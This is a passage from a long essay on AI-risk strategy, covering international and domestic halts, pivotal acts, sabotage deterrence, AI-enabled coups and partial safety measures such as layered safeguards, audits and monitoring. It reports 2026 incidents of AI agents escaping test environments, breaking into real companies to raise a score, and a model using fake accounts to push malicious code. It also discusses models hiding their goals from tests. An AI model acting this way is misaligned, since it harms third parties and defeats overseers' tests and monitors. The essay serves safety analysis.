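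Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%, and he gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. If everything short of catastrophe counts as a good outcome, *g* is 85%. If the chance of alignment is 2%, the overall chance of success is between about 6% and 19%. The lower figure may be too low because other kinds of halt are possible, and the upper figure may be too high because a future can avoid catastrophe and still go badly.

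A reader commenting on the plan thought it neglected politics. Most politicians don't connect AI safety with relations with China, and a president who took superintelligence seriously might take over the AI companies. The scenario needs leaders who understand the danger but leave the technology in private hands, and the reader doubted that leaders would do both.

### Slowing down in one country

Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. In its paper on domestic regulation, the AI Futures Project suggests four policies, which independent auditors would enforce from inside the companies.

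| Policy | How it would work | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | Companies prepare training data beforehand, and staff keep making models cheaper to run |
| Quotas for computing power | For example, 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Some safety research also makes AI more capable, and companies may avoid useful experiments that would reveal secrets |
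| Older models only | Companies do AI research only with models at least nine months old | Auditors have to decide which uses count as AI research |
| Limit on risk | Assessors estimate each company's risk of an existential catastrophe, and the government caps it | Companies put pressure on the assessors, or a government uses them against a company it dislikes |

The project recommends starting with the simplest policy, but rates a limit on risk as the best option if officials could run it well. If the limit were about 1% a month for each company, three companies at that limit would together reach a 40% risk in about 17 months. By comparison, the US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

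A domestic slowdown is much easier to start than a treaty. The project thinks the US government could require one now with little preparation, although Congress might have to approve some versions. But the US would lose its lead if it slowed down for long and China did not. The project puts that lead at four to eight months and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese companies would slow down too, because they rely heavily on American algorithms and on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). MIRI's estimate of six months is less hopeful. Either way, the time gained is short for someone who thinks alignment needs decades.

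For a pessimist, then, domestic regulation is valuable mostly for what it could lead to. China might copy it for its own safety, and officials and auditors would learn how to enforce a limit before they had to negotiate one. It could also give companies time to protect their models from theft. The US gains very little by racing ahead if China can steal an advanced model soon after an American company trains it.

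### How an agreement could break down

A country could openly leave the agreement and keep its chips. MIRI's draft is vulnerable to this because it lets data centres keep running. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version and rely on other countries to act quickly if one leaves.

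Plan A would put new data centres where the other side could destroy them, so that a country that left would lose the computing power it had gained since the agreement. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects to putting Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Nuclear deterrence works partly because enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to strike back. A data centre built to be vulnerable lacks that protection, so in a crisis or a false alarm each side might want to seize or destroy the other's first. The objection is serious, because the arrangement would be stable only if neither side could destroy the other's computing power and keep its own.

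Secret projects worry people more, but they would be slow if they had few chips. In Gan's model, described earlier, quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research. On that assumption, a project with the 1.5% of chips that Plan A's inspectors might miss would work at about 12% of full speed. If the last stage of development took 18 months at full speed, the secret project would need about 12 years, which is consistent with the AI Futures Project's own estimate of more than a decade. With 6% of the chips, it would need only about six years, so the plan depends on inspectors finding nearly all the chips.

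Plan A also makes cheating easier by publishing everyone's research, which a secret project could use. To limit this, the AI Futures Project would get most of the progress from larger training runs, which a small secret project can't copy. It also argues that openness lets outsiders spot dangerous work. MIRI's proposed ban on research would give a secret project less to copy but would require much closer supervision of researchers.

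Better algorithms could threaten a halt even if nobody hides any chips. If the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability kept falling to a third each year, it would fall nearly 60,000-fold in a decade, and inspectors would eventually have to worry about ordinary home computers. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need far less hardware from the start. MIRI proposes banning the research, but admits that the agreement would not be robust if such an approach succeeded. The AI Futures Project accepts that a halt would eventually fail and plans to use the AI available before then. I think either arrangement could plausibly last ten years, but I wouldn't trust either to last fifty.

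Some critics fear the enforcement of a halt more than the AI it would prevent, because an authority that tracks chips, inspects data centres and questions scientists could abuse its powers. Scher and colleagues reply that governments already restrict nuclear research and inspect nuclear sites, and that narrow powers and shared control would limit the abuse. They add that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control an aligned superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more. This last argument is strongest for someone who expects alignment to succeed. A pessimist expects nobody to control the superintelligence, and so has to compare the risk of tyranny with the risk of extinction.

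### The evidence from 2026

A halt looks more likely than it did a year ago, though mainly because of what people inside AI companies have said. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. He later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

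A week after the disclosure, AI company employees published the "Pacing the Frontier" statement. It had more than 1,200 signatures within about a day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and both their companies endorsed it. An early count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* suggests that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed.

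The letter's signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Soares thought the wording far too soft, and said that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz thought the letter needed soft wording to get so many important signatures, and both he and Kokotajlo became more hopeful. The letter is good evidence that companies would accept a halt that applied to everybody, but much weaker evidence that a company would stop alone.

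In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continued during the delay. The delay shows that a leading company will voluntarily give up some time, but people who think alignment is unlikely to succeed in time need a delay of years.

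Companies that try to slow down together may also run into competition law. One OpenAI employee who signed the July letter named antitrust as an obstacle. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks. A slowdown required by law would avoid most of this problem.

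The governments have moved less than the companies. President Trump called the fear of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" in September, according to the Associated Press. By early November he didn't mind guardrails, Reuters reported, as long as they didn't leave the US far behind China. Later that month he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. Relations with China over AI were poor. In September, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation in talks with the US in July. The two governments have at least discussed AI, but neither has offered to stop if the other does.

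How far all this should raise *h* is a matter of judgement. Someone who began the year with *h* at 10% might think the companies' change of attitude three times as likely in a world heading for a halt as in one that isn't. That would raise their estimate to 25%. If they also thought the US government's continued opposition half as likely in a world heading for a halt, the estimate would fall back to about 14%. In the earlier starting case, that net rise of four points would add about 1.6 points to the overall chance of success, nearly as much as alignment without a halt contributes.

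## Using a limited AI to stop all others

The halts described so far all need governments to agree. Some researchers who doubted that governments ever would have considered what they call a pivotal act, in which the first group with a powerful enough AI uses it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. This appeals to people who are pessimistic about alignment because the AI would have to do only one job safely.

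### What counts as a pivotal act

Yudkowsky defined "pivotal act" in 2015 on Arbital, a reference site about alignment and other subjects. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines it as an action that will "make a large positive difference a billion years later". Researchers at first used "pivotal" for catastrophes as well, but since late 2021 they have reserved it for good events that "decisively settle a win, or drastically increase the probability of a win".

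The page compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up. An ace is a superintelligence, which leads to a good future if it is red and to catastrophe if it is black. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. A card that raised it from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal, and a card that slowed the deal by 1% would not be pivotal either.

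By this test, curing cancer isn't pivotal. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture, isn't either, because a proof would leave the alignment problem unsolved. The definition doesn't imply that smaller gains, such as raising the chance of survival by one percentage point, are worthless.

Yudkowsky asked people not to stretch the definition of "pivotal act" because he expected them to try. For example, someone with a grant for AI safety might write about truck drivers losing their jobs to robots, then argue that unemployment makes countries more hostile and an AI arms race more likely. Raemon complains in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* that people had begun to use the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. Bensinger replied that a delay can qualify if it comes with a plan for using the time. If another project would make the world safe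 within six years, an act that delays AGI by six years is enough. Otherwise, the delay has to last as long as alignment takes.

A pivotal act can help without directly stopping other developers. In one of Arbital's examples, an AI copies 50 researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. In one week, each could do about 190 years of work on alignment. They might still fail, but they would have far better odds than researchers who had to keep pace with their rivals.

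### Why one task might be easier

An AI that people trust with everything needs goals they would still endorse after it had reshaped the world. An AI built for a single task just has to do the task, avoid serious side effects and stop. Its developers could also leave out abilities it doesn't need. The AI that copies the researchers, for example, can't model human minds in detail, which should make it worse at manipulating people.

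In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AGI that could carry out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought nearly all the difficulty was in getting from almost certain extinction to a substantial chance that anyone would survive.

A useless AI would easily meet that standard. A rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it is perfectly safe, as the Arbital page points out, but nobody could use it for a pivotal act. Developers would need a task that changes the world's prospects but doesn't require an AI capable of almost everything else. According to the page, such a task is hard to find because most interesting tasks seem to require general intelligence.

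### The premises

The case for planning a pivotal act has five premises:

- Other developers will build equally powerful AI soon after the first.
- Persuasion and treaties will not stop them.
- Developers can make a limited AI safe enough in time.
- Its act would be enough to end the danger.
- The people who command it would use it well.

The premise about other developers looks sound, since estimates of America's lead over China are well under a year. Building one safe AI also doesn't make the next one safe. If each of five later developers had an independent 20% chance of building an AI that killed everyone, there would be a 67% chance that at least one did. But a safe AI with a head start might protect people without stopping other developers, for instance by developing vaccines, deterring attacks and helping rivals negotiate. The commenter who suggested this admitted that a careful developer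 could lose its head start, because safety work takes time.

Christiano shares some of Yudkowsky's doubts about persuasion. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he writes that the world might well respond unproductively even if there were a consensus about the danger. There is less reason for these doubts now than in 2022, because the leaders and staff of AI companies have since asked for the means to slow down.

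Pessimism about alignment affects the premise about a limited AI in two ways. It gives people a reason to look for an easier task, but it also makes them less likely to succeed at the easier task. Let *b* be the chance that developers make a limited AI safe enough in time, *c* the chance that its act is enough to stop everyone else, and *u* the chance that the people in command use it well. If the act only forces a halt, the outcome also depends on *g*, the chance that a halt ends well. A project that has to choose between a limited AI and one that people could trust with everything should prefer the limited one if

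*b·c·u·g > a*

If *c* and *u* are 50% and *g* is 40%, *b* has to be more than ten times as large as *a*. The table compares three people who accept those figures.

| View of alignment | *a* | *b* | Chance of a good outcome through a limited AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly hopeful | 20% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Doubts that anyone can give an AI human values | 2% | 30% | 3.0% |
| Doubts that anyone can give an AI any goal reliably | 2% | 3% | 0.3% |

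Only the person in the middle row should prefer a limited AI, and only slightly. The person in the bottom row is just as pessimistic about full alignment but has no reason to expect a narrower task to go much better. What researchers know about training supports the bottom row more than the middle one, because a high score in training doesn't show that a model has the intended goal, whether that goal is narrow or broad.

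### Weak enough to be safe, strong enough to work

Yudkowsky himself argued in *AGI Ruin* that an AI weak enough to be safe could not stop every other developer. The other developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the group that would try, so the group would need an AI that can do things its own members can't. Such an AI would not be safe merely because it is limited. His usual example of a pivotal act is disabling the world's AI chips. He said he didn't advocate this and was using it to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be.

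The group also could not rehearse the task under real conditions. Succeeding in 300 out of 300 trials is normally good evidence that an AI fails less than 1% of the time. But this holds only if the real task resembles the trials, and the AI would move from a setting where it could do little harm to one where it could kill everyone.

His argument relies on the premise that persuasion will fail. If the other developers were willing to stop, a much weaker AI could help them do it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI systems could check whether a project was keeping to its declared limits without revealing its secrets. Such a system could not force an unwilling country to stop, but it could make an agreement easier to accept.

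A commenter on one of Critch's posts made the related point that more technical ability reduces a group's need for political power, and vice versa. A group with unlimited political power would need no advanced AI, for example, but realistic plans need some of both. A treaty that covered most of the world's chips would therefore leave less for a limited AI to do, and the smaller task might be safe to give it.

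Another critic, in the discussion of Raemon's post, objected to dividing AI systems into weak and strong and actions into pivotal and useless. The critic expected AI safety to work like safety at a nuclear power plant, where engineers add many layers of protection and heroic interventions contribute little. Bensinger answered that most complicated problems may be like this, but that AGI would be new, and one can't tell from a general rule about complicated problems whether it is an exception. He thinks most of humanity's hope lies in someone carrying out a pivotal act. In a similar exchange, a researcher who took the opposite side put the chance that such an act would be the solution at 2% to 5%.

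Bensinger suggested a less destructive act, in which an AI makes fast-running copies of the best human thinkers. The copies would watch over AI projects and intervene before anything dangerous happens. This might need less force than disabling chips everywhere. But an AI that could copy a human brain would be extremely powerful, so Yudkowsky's objection still applies.

### The harm in planning one

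Critch thinks that planning a pivotal act does harm even if nobody carries it out. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he reports meeting at least a dozen people who seriously believed that an AI developer should use its AGI to shut down all its competitors by force. He agrees with them that AGI could cause extinction, and that somebody would probably build an unsafe one if the world allowed it. But he denies that the first developer therefore has to do everything itself. Before it builds AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who didn't believe in the danger. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

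A company that planned to overpower its competitors would have to hire people who were comfortable with that. Other institutions would be reluctant to work with it. As it grew, its employees would know one another less well and might begin to suspect colleagues of disloyalty. If the company built a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. Competitors would probably hear of the plan from former employees, fear for their property and even their safety, and take more risks to build a powerful AI first.

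The company would cause this harm whether or not it won the race. Suppose it has a 5% chance of being first with a suitable AI, and its act would then add 20 percentage points to the chance of survival. On average, the plan adds 1 point. If the fear the plan created lowered the chance of a negotiated halt by 3 points, that would reduce the chance of survival by about 1.1 points in the earlier starting case, slightly more than the plan adds.

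The people making the plan are also in a poor position to judge it. The group most confident in such a plan is the most likely to act on it, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Yudkowsky's warning about people who feel sure that breaking the rules is justified also applies to an AI company as much as to a lone attacker.

Critch thinks humanity should be able to disable the hardware of an AI that has escaped control, but that AI developers shouldn't be the ones planning to build the means to do it. According to him, the successful AI companies did not favour pivotal acts either. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* collects the views of eight team members, one of whom later explained that most of them would think it unlikely that the world needs a single decisive act by a small group.

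Bensinger replied that treating the idea as shameful would leave people unprepared if a pivotal act turned out to be necessary. A developer that had never been able to discuss one openly might rush into a bad plan at the last minute. He compared excessive caution to the US drug regulator's restrictions on Covid tests early in the pandemic, which prevented some harm from the tests but did much more harm by leaving people untested. Similarly, a careful developer that refuses to act avoids causing a disaster itself, but a careless competitor may cause one soon afterwards. This is a good argument for studying pivotal acts in public, but a much weaker one for a company to adopt one as its plan, because studying them doesn't require the company to threaten anybody.

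### Pivotal processes

Critch agrees that the world needs a large change of course, but he wants many institutions to bring it about through what *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) calls a pivotal process. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can shut down hardware that seems to be running a rogue AI. Creating this system would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built part of it and installed it in their own territory. Critch thinks the process would be safer because it could happen in stages and would give rivals less reason for alarm.

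Yudkowsky replied that the example sounded less frightening than his own only because it was vaguer. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to a country that refused. Other commenters pointed out that software complex enough to recognise a rogue AI might also be complex enough for that AI to hack, and that a false alarm could lead a system based in the United States to attack a computer in China or Russia.

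Critch claimed only that a process was safer and more practical than an act by a single institution, not that it would succeed. Its chance of success depends largely on how many refusals it can tolerate. Suppose 20 countries each have an independent 95% chance of doing their part. If the process needs all 20, it has a 36% chance of success, but if any 15 are enough, its chance is above 99.9%. Critics of pivotal acts tend to assume that the process can tolerate several refusals, while defenders think a single holdout can destroy everybody. A country with very few chips would take many years to do that, which makes the critics' view more plausible as long as inspectors can find nearly all the chips.

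A process also takes time. Christiano used to expect AI to transform the economy fairly gradually, with world output doubling over four years before it first doubled in one. In 2026, a researcher who had recently spoken to him reported that Christiano now thinks this is only 40% likely.

MIRI's draft treaty and Plan A are far more detailed than Critch's example, and both could count as pivotal processes. Yudkowsky has moved some way towards Critch's position, since he now wants governments to ban superintelligence by law. Unlike Critch in 2022, he says openly that governments would have to enforce the ban. But nobody has shown that a process within ordinary politics would be enough, because the governments that matter most haven't agreed to one.

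### National AI projects

A government could also attempt something like the pivotal act that Yudkowsky imagined a laboratory carrying out. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) describe a "US National Project", in which the American government takes control of the country's leading AI development and races to build systems far more capable than human experts. It then uses them to gain an overwhelming military advantage and prevent other countries from building dangerous AI. The project would need better alignment than a pivotal act, because it would rely on AI systems that rapidly improve their successors, while a pivotal act is supposed to need only a limited AI.

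Barnett and Scher think the project would be less dangerous if it aimed at one specific strategic capability, which might let it use weaker AI. It might also gain an economic advantage from AI systems that do ordinary jobs, without making them any more capable. Both suggestions bring the project closer to a pivotal act, but Barnett and Scher still oppose it. They list seven ways it could fail:

- the US lead is too small;
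- dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists or hostile states;
- the project starts a war;
- hardware or software limits prevent further progress;
- the AI is misaligned;
- even very advanced AI doesn't give the US a decisive advantage;
- the government abuses its power, or doesn't dare to use it.

Even with an 80% chance of avoiding each failure, given that it had avoided the earlier ones, the project would have only a 21% chance of avoiding all seven. Barnett and Scher also rated the risks of four possible futures.

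| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Little government intervention | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Two researchers who favour a halt made these judgements, and the ratings for an agreed halt don't include the difficulty of getting one.

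A race between countries would also raise the risk that officials are willing to take. Hendrycks and colleagues think that fear of losing to a rival could lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. A 10% chance would be more than 30,000 times the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, when he accepted at most a three-in-a-million risk of igniting the atmosphere.

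### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think countries would sabotage a rival's national project before it succeeded if they expected the rival to dominate them or lose control of its AI. They might start with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and physically attack data centres as a last resort. If every government knows this, none will try for superintelligence alone. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

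Like a pivotal act, the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues would stop AI projects without their owners' consent. But governments would use means they already have, so nobody would have to make an advanced AI safe first. That is a large advantage for someone who expects alignment to fail. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast their proposal with a pivotal act because they want a stable stalemate in which no country gains control over the rest. A stalemate would be pivotal in Yudkowsky's sense only if people used the time it gave them to make the world safe.

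Deterrence would also make it much harder for anyone else to carry out a pivotal act. If three rival governments each had an independent 60% chance of disabling a project in time, the project would have a 6.4% chance of surviving. The unilateralist's curse applies to sabotage too, because the most suspicious government would in effect decide for everyone. A government could attack a harmless data centre by mistake and start a wider conflict. To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections, clear warnings about what would provoke an attack, and building large data centres away from cities.

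The arrangement depends on governments being able to see and damage one another's projects. Barnett and Scher note that security would have to keep terrorists out while still letting foreign governments in. Better algorithms could also let a project run on fewer chips, which would make it easier to hide. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that burying a large data centre would take years and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and that a rival could sabotage it during construction.

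Plan A's deliberately vulnerable data centres would make deterrence part of an agreement. This would remove some of the uncertainty about whether sabotage would work, but not the temptation to strike first.

### AI-enabled coups

An AI strong enough to stop every other developer would also give whoever commanded it enormous power. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that this power is the fundamental danger of superintelligence, whether or not the AI escapes control. He adds that alignment research, although well intentioned, often speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Someone who agrees should put *u*, the chance that the people in command use the AI well, below the 50% in the earlier example. The same worry applies to an AI that people could trust with everything, because it would also do what its commanders wanted.

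In an AI-enabled coup, a small group would use AI to seize control of a country without needing the soldiers and officials who could once have refused to help. The group might need much the same capabilities as one planning a pivotal act, but it would keep its power afterwards. A group carrying out a pivotal act is supposed to end the danger from AI and then let people decide their own future. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell the two groups apart beforehand, and a group that began with good intentions might change its mind once nobody could remove it.

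A coup could also help a misaligned AI. One participant in a discussion of the subject argued that the plotters would have to rely on AI to seize power and couldn't easily have other people check it at the same time. A secret pivotal act has the same weakness, because secrecy leaves fewer people to notice if the AI has the wrong goals, or to object if its commanders have bad ones.

One safeguard is to require several independent institutions to approve any such use of AI. Suppose three institutions each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving a seizure of power and a 70% chance of approving a justified pivotal act. If their judgements are independent, all three would approve a seizure only once in 1,000 times, but would also block about two thirds of justified acts. That loss is serious only for someone who expects a safe enough AI to exist in time.

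## Partial safety measures

Most safety work at AI companies consists of partial safety measures, which are far less dramatic than a pivotal act. Researchers test models before release, study their internal workings, train them to refuse dangerous requests and restrict which computers they can reach.

Someone who puts *a* at 2% can still have a good reason to support this work, because the difficulty of alignment is uncertain. Suppose they give 5% credence to a view on which present methods have a 40% chance of success, and think those methods are useless otherwise. Measures that raised the 40% to 60% would raise *a* from 2% to 3%, although they would make no difference if that view is wrong. Companies will also build these systems whether or not this person helps, unless somebody stops them.

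### How weak safeguards add up

Suppose a company has three safeguards, and each misses half of all dangerous failures. If their misses are independent, 12.5% of those failures (0.5³) get past all three. If they all miss the same failures, 50% get through, the same as with one safeguard.

Real safeguards probably fall in between. In the middle column of the table, one fifth of the failures get past every safeguard. Each safeguard independently misses 37.5% of the rest, so it still misses half of all failures.

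| Number of safeguards | Independent misses | A fifth of failures invisible to all | Identical misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 24.2% | 50% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 20.2% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 50% |

When safeguards miss failures independently of one another, increasing their number from three to ten reduces the failures that get through by a factor of more than 100. In the middle column, the same increase reduces them only from 24% to 20%. More safeguards of the same kind would help a company in that position little, so it needs one that fails for different reasons.

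Several safety measures can all miss the same failure, and this problem is likely to be worst for the failures that pessimists fear most. A model that was hiding its goals would have a reason to behave well in every test it recognised, so ten behavioural tests could all miss it.

Ordinary mistakes can leave shared gaps too. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and that this set contained a fourth incident. Checking the original 141,000 more carefully would not have found it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

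A 2025 proposal from Anthropic would have developers audit a model with several imperfect methods in parallel. If they saw signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, undo the later stages of training and try again. If attempts kept failing in the same way, they would change plans and try to explain why alignment looks intractable.

The more often training produces misaligned models, the less reassuring it is when a model passes an audit. Suppose audits catch 90% of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, about 9% of the models that pass are misaligned. If 90% of attempts do, the figure is 47%, and if 99% do, it is 91%. People who agree about how accurate the audits are can therefore disagree about whether to trust a model that passed, because they have different estimates of how often training goes wrong.

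### Karnofsky's path to survival

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, argued that modest measures and some luck could be enough to avoid an AI takeover. He put the chance of avoiding one above 10% even if the AI safety field stopped growing and produced no surprising insights.

The first step is to build AI of roughly human ability that does what its developers intend. Karnofsky thought this could turn out to be trivial or extremely hard. It depends partly on how accurately people can judge a model's work, since a model that can fool them learns that doing so earns reward. It also depends on whether developers reward each step of the work or only the final result, because rewarding only the result leaves more room for deception. Companies could improve their chances with fairly simple measures, such as using other AIs to find faults in a model's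 work and deliberately provoking bad behaviour in order to train it away.

Next, the safe systems have to become much more common than dangerous ones. If alignment at this level is cheap, most companies will use it, and the world will have a great many trustworthy AI workers. These workers could study alignment, gather evidence of danger and help enforce safety standards. Meanwhile, other AIs would be speeding up the development of more dangerous systems.

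The safe systems therefore have to change the situation before more dangerous ones arrive. Karnofsky suggested three ways this could happen:

- researchers find a cheap alignment method that keeps working as AI improves, and everyone adopts it;
- a convincing demonstration of danger leads governments to enforce strict standards;
- AI becomes so good at repairing security flaws that people can contain even very capable systems.

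After that, people and their aligned systems would be numerous enough to keep misaligned AI rare. Karnofsky admitted that a heavily outnumbered misaligned AI might still cause a catastrophe, but thought optimism was the right default from that point.

He considered three objections. AI might leap far beyond its supervisors before anyone has aligned a human-level system. Human-level ability might require ambitious goals of the AI's own. Attack might also be so much easier than defence that a few misaligned systems could defeat many aligned ones. He put each below 50%, but together they could still make disaster likely. If each had an independent 40% chance of being right, and any one of them was fatal, the chance of escaping all three would be 0.6³, or about 22%. If the three were right or wrong together, that chance would rise to 60%.

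One of Karnofsky's reasons for hope has weakened. In 2023 the best models learned mostly by predicting text, with only a little training by reward, which he thought was fairly favourable. He guessed that developers would come to rely more on rewarding results, and they have.

Karnofsky expected society to handle AI badly even if things turned out well. He compared society's defences to a bed net with gaping holes, under which a person may still avoid malaria. The comparison works if the dangers are many, separate and modest, but much less well in Yudkowsky's scenario, where a single capable AI would search for the holes.

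### Improving what companies would do anyway

In a 2023 talk, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, asked what a company could do if it had to use powerful AI very soon. His hypothetical company is about to build such a system and expects a less careful developer to cause a catastrophe if it holds back. By default, it would train a model on a huge amount of text and then reward it for work that people approve of.

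Shlegeris saw two basic ways this could go wrong. People might approve harmful work because they lack information the model has about the consequences. Or the model might behave well throughout training and badly once it has real power, like the flattering daughters in *King Lear*.

Reviewers could use AI to help them check a model's answers, much as they already use search engines. Developers could test the model in staged situations where it seems to have a chance to do serious harm. They could also keep AI out of jobs in which one bad decision would be catastrophic, such as controlling nuclear weapons. If they had time to spare, they could give up some performance by using a less capable model, or by training it to imitate people instead of rewarding it for answers people like.

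Companies can also monitor models they don't fully trust, although the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that this is getting harder.

No theory guarantees that any of these measures will work. Shlegeris later regretted how relaxed the talk had sounded. He estimated a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover if companies deployed transformative AI within ten years on such a plan, and he called that risk totally unacceptable. He still wanted companies to have the plan, because he thought they would probably do something riskier without it. With slower development and much stronger evidence of safety, he thought it might be reasonable to aim for a risk of about 1%.

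Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* distinguishes two ways to make a company safer: persuading it to sacrifice more usefulness for safety, and finding measures that provide more safety for the same sacrifice. If a company will devote only 1% of its computing power to safety, a mediocre method that needs 1% helps more than an excellent one that needs 10%.

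### Plans for different amounts of political will

In October 2025, Shlegeris's colleague Ryan Greenblatt ranked plans by how much political will they need. Plan A needs enough for an international slowdown like the one described earlier. Plan B needs a national government that will go to great lengths to gain time for its own companies. Plan C needs only a responsible company in the lead. Plan D is for a situation where the leading company doesn't take the danger seriously but employs a few people who do.

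*distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* describes what a company should do under Plan C, which assumes the company is one to 12 months ahead of competitors and would slow down for several months to reduce the risk. Under the plan, the company should normally keep developing its AI until it could take over safety research, then pause and use most of its lead to make that AI trustworthy. The roadmap calls a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome". It recommends going ahead in some dangerous situations because competitors would be even more dangerous.

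Another option in the roadmap is for the company to let competitors overtake it. The company could then put all its resources into safety research and offer the results to the new leader. This would show governments that the company really was worried, but the new leader might ignore the research, and few chief executives would agree to the plan.

### Ten people with little influence

*Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025) considers the lowest level of political will, where a company only claims to care about AI risk but ten of its employees are really concerned about misalignment. These employees can do roughly what they like as long as tolerating them is easier for the company than dismissing them.

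Their measures therefore have to use few resources and cause almost no trouble for anyone else, because managers will reverse anything that slows down other teams. Within those limits, the ten can gather evidence of danger that might persuade the company to do more. They can also add safeguards that make a serious failure less likely, and try to produce a model that is as safe as possible to rely on for further research.

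Shlegeris imagined the team having 3% of the company's computing power. A commenter with experience at Google thought 0.3% more realistic, because ten people out of 1,000 would be only 1% of the staff and the company would value their work less than other research. The commenter also thought that almost anything useful the team did would disturb other people's work, partly because a safety team has to keep asking busy colleagues for information. Shlegeris accepted that some of the ten would need unusual political skill, and the commenter agreed that a team could do useful work with 0.3%.

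Outsiders can help by developing methods that are ready to use. Suppose three careless companies each have an independent 60% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of avoiding one is then 6.4%. If a team at one company halves that company's risk, the chance rises to 11.2%. If outside researchers publish a method cheap enough that all three companies adopt it, and it cuts each company's risk by only a quarter, the chance rises to 16.6%.

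Shlegeris suggests that if one careless company is well ahead, more responsible companies should perhaps focus more on research the leader could adopt than on making their own models safer. If several careless companies are evenly matched, he suggests that concerned employees work on their own company's systems and leave public research to people elsewhere. He usually advises such employees not to resign if their company has very few safety staff.

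### How models behaved in 2026

Models did serious harm during tests in 2026, and later tests found less misbehaviour in newer models. That summer, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. In one case, the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

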